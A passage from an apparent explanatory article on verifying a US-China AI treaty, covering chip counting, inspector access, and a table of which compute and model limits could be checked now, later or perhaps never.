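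Dodge and Hochberg's own forecast that Western control of the chip supply will fade is also a reason to start counting chips soon. As China builds its own industry, America will lose the ability to deny it chips and to count them from outside. America would then have to rely on inspectors inside Chinese factories, whom Beijing could refuse to admit. Beginning the count while most advanced chips still come from Taiwan would give negotiators a much better starting figure.

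American officials might prefer a chip embargo to a chip count because an embargo binds only China. A count would bind both countries, and Chinese inspectors would have more to examine because America has far more chips. This is an objection to a treaty's terms and does not show that the treaty would be impossible to verify.

### Which limits inspectors could check

The methods are at such different stages that a treaty's text would decide how far anyone could verify it.

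| Prospect | Limits |
|---|---|
| Checkable now, if inspectors have access | Output of advanced chip factories; new large data centres; number of chips at declared sites; chips that owners have switched off |
| Checkable after more development | Size of training runs in data centres that still serve customers; tests of a rival's models; bans on using models for AI research |
| May never be checkable with confidence | Small experiments; small hidden clusters; secret copies of weights; human control of military decisions |

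The limits in the first row are blunt. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off more easily than they can confirm that it is used only to answer customers' questions, so a treaty signed soon would probably have to shut down or freeze more than its supporters would like. Waiting for better verification tools would spare more of the industry, but algorithms would improve in the meantime. A dangerous training run would then need fewer chips, and inspectors would have to find smaller sites.
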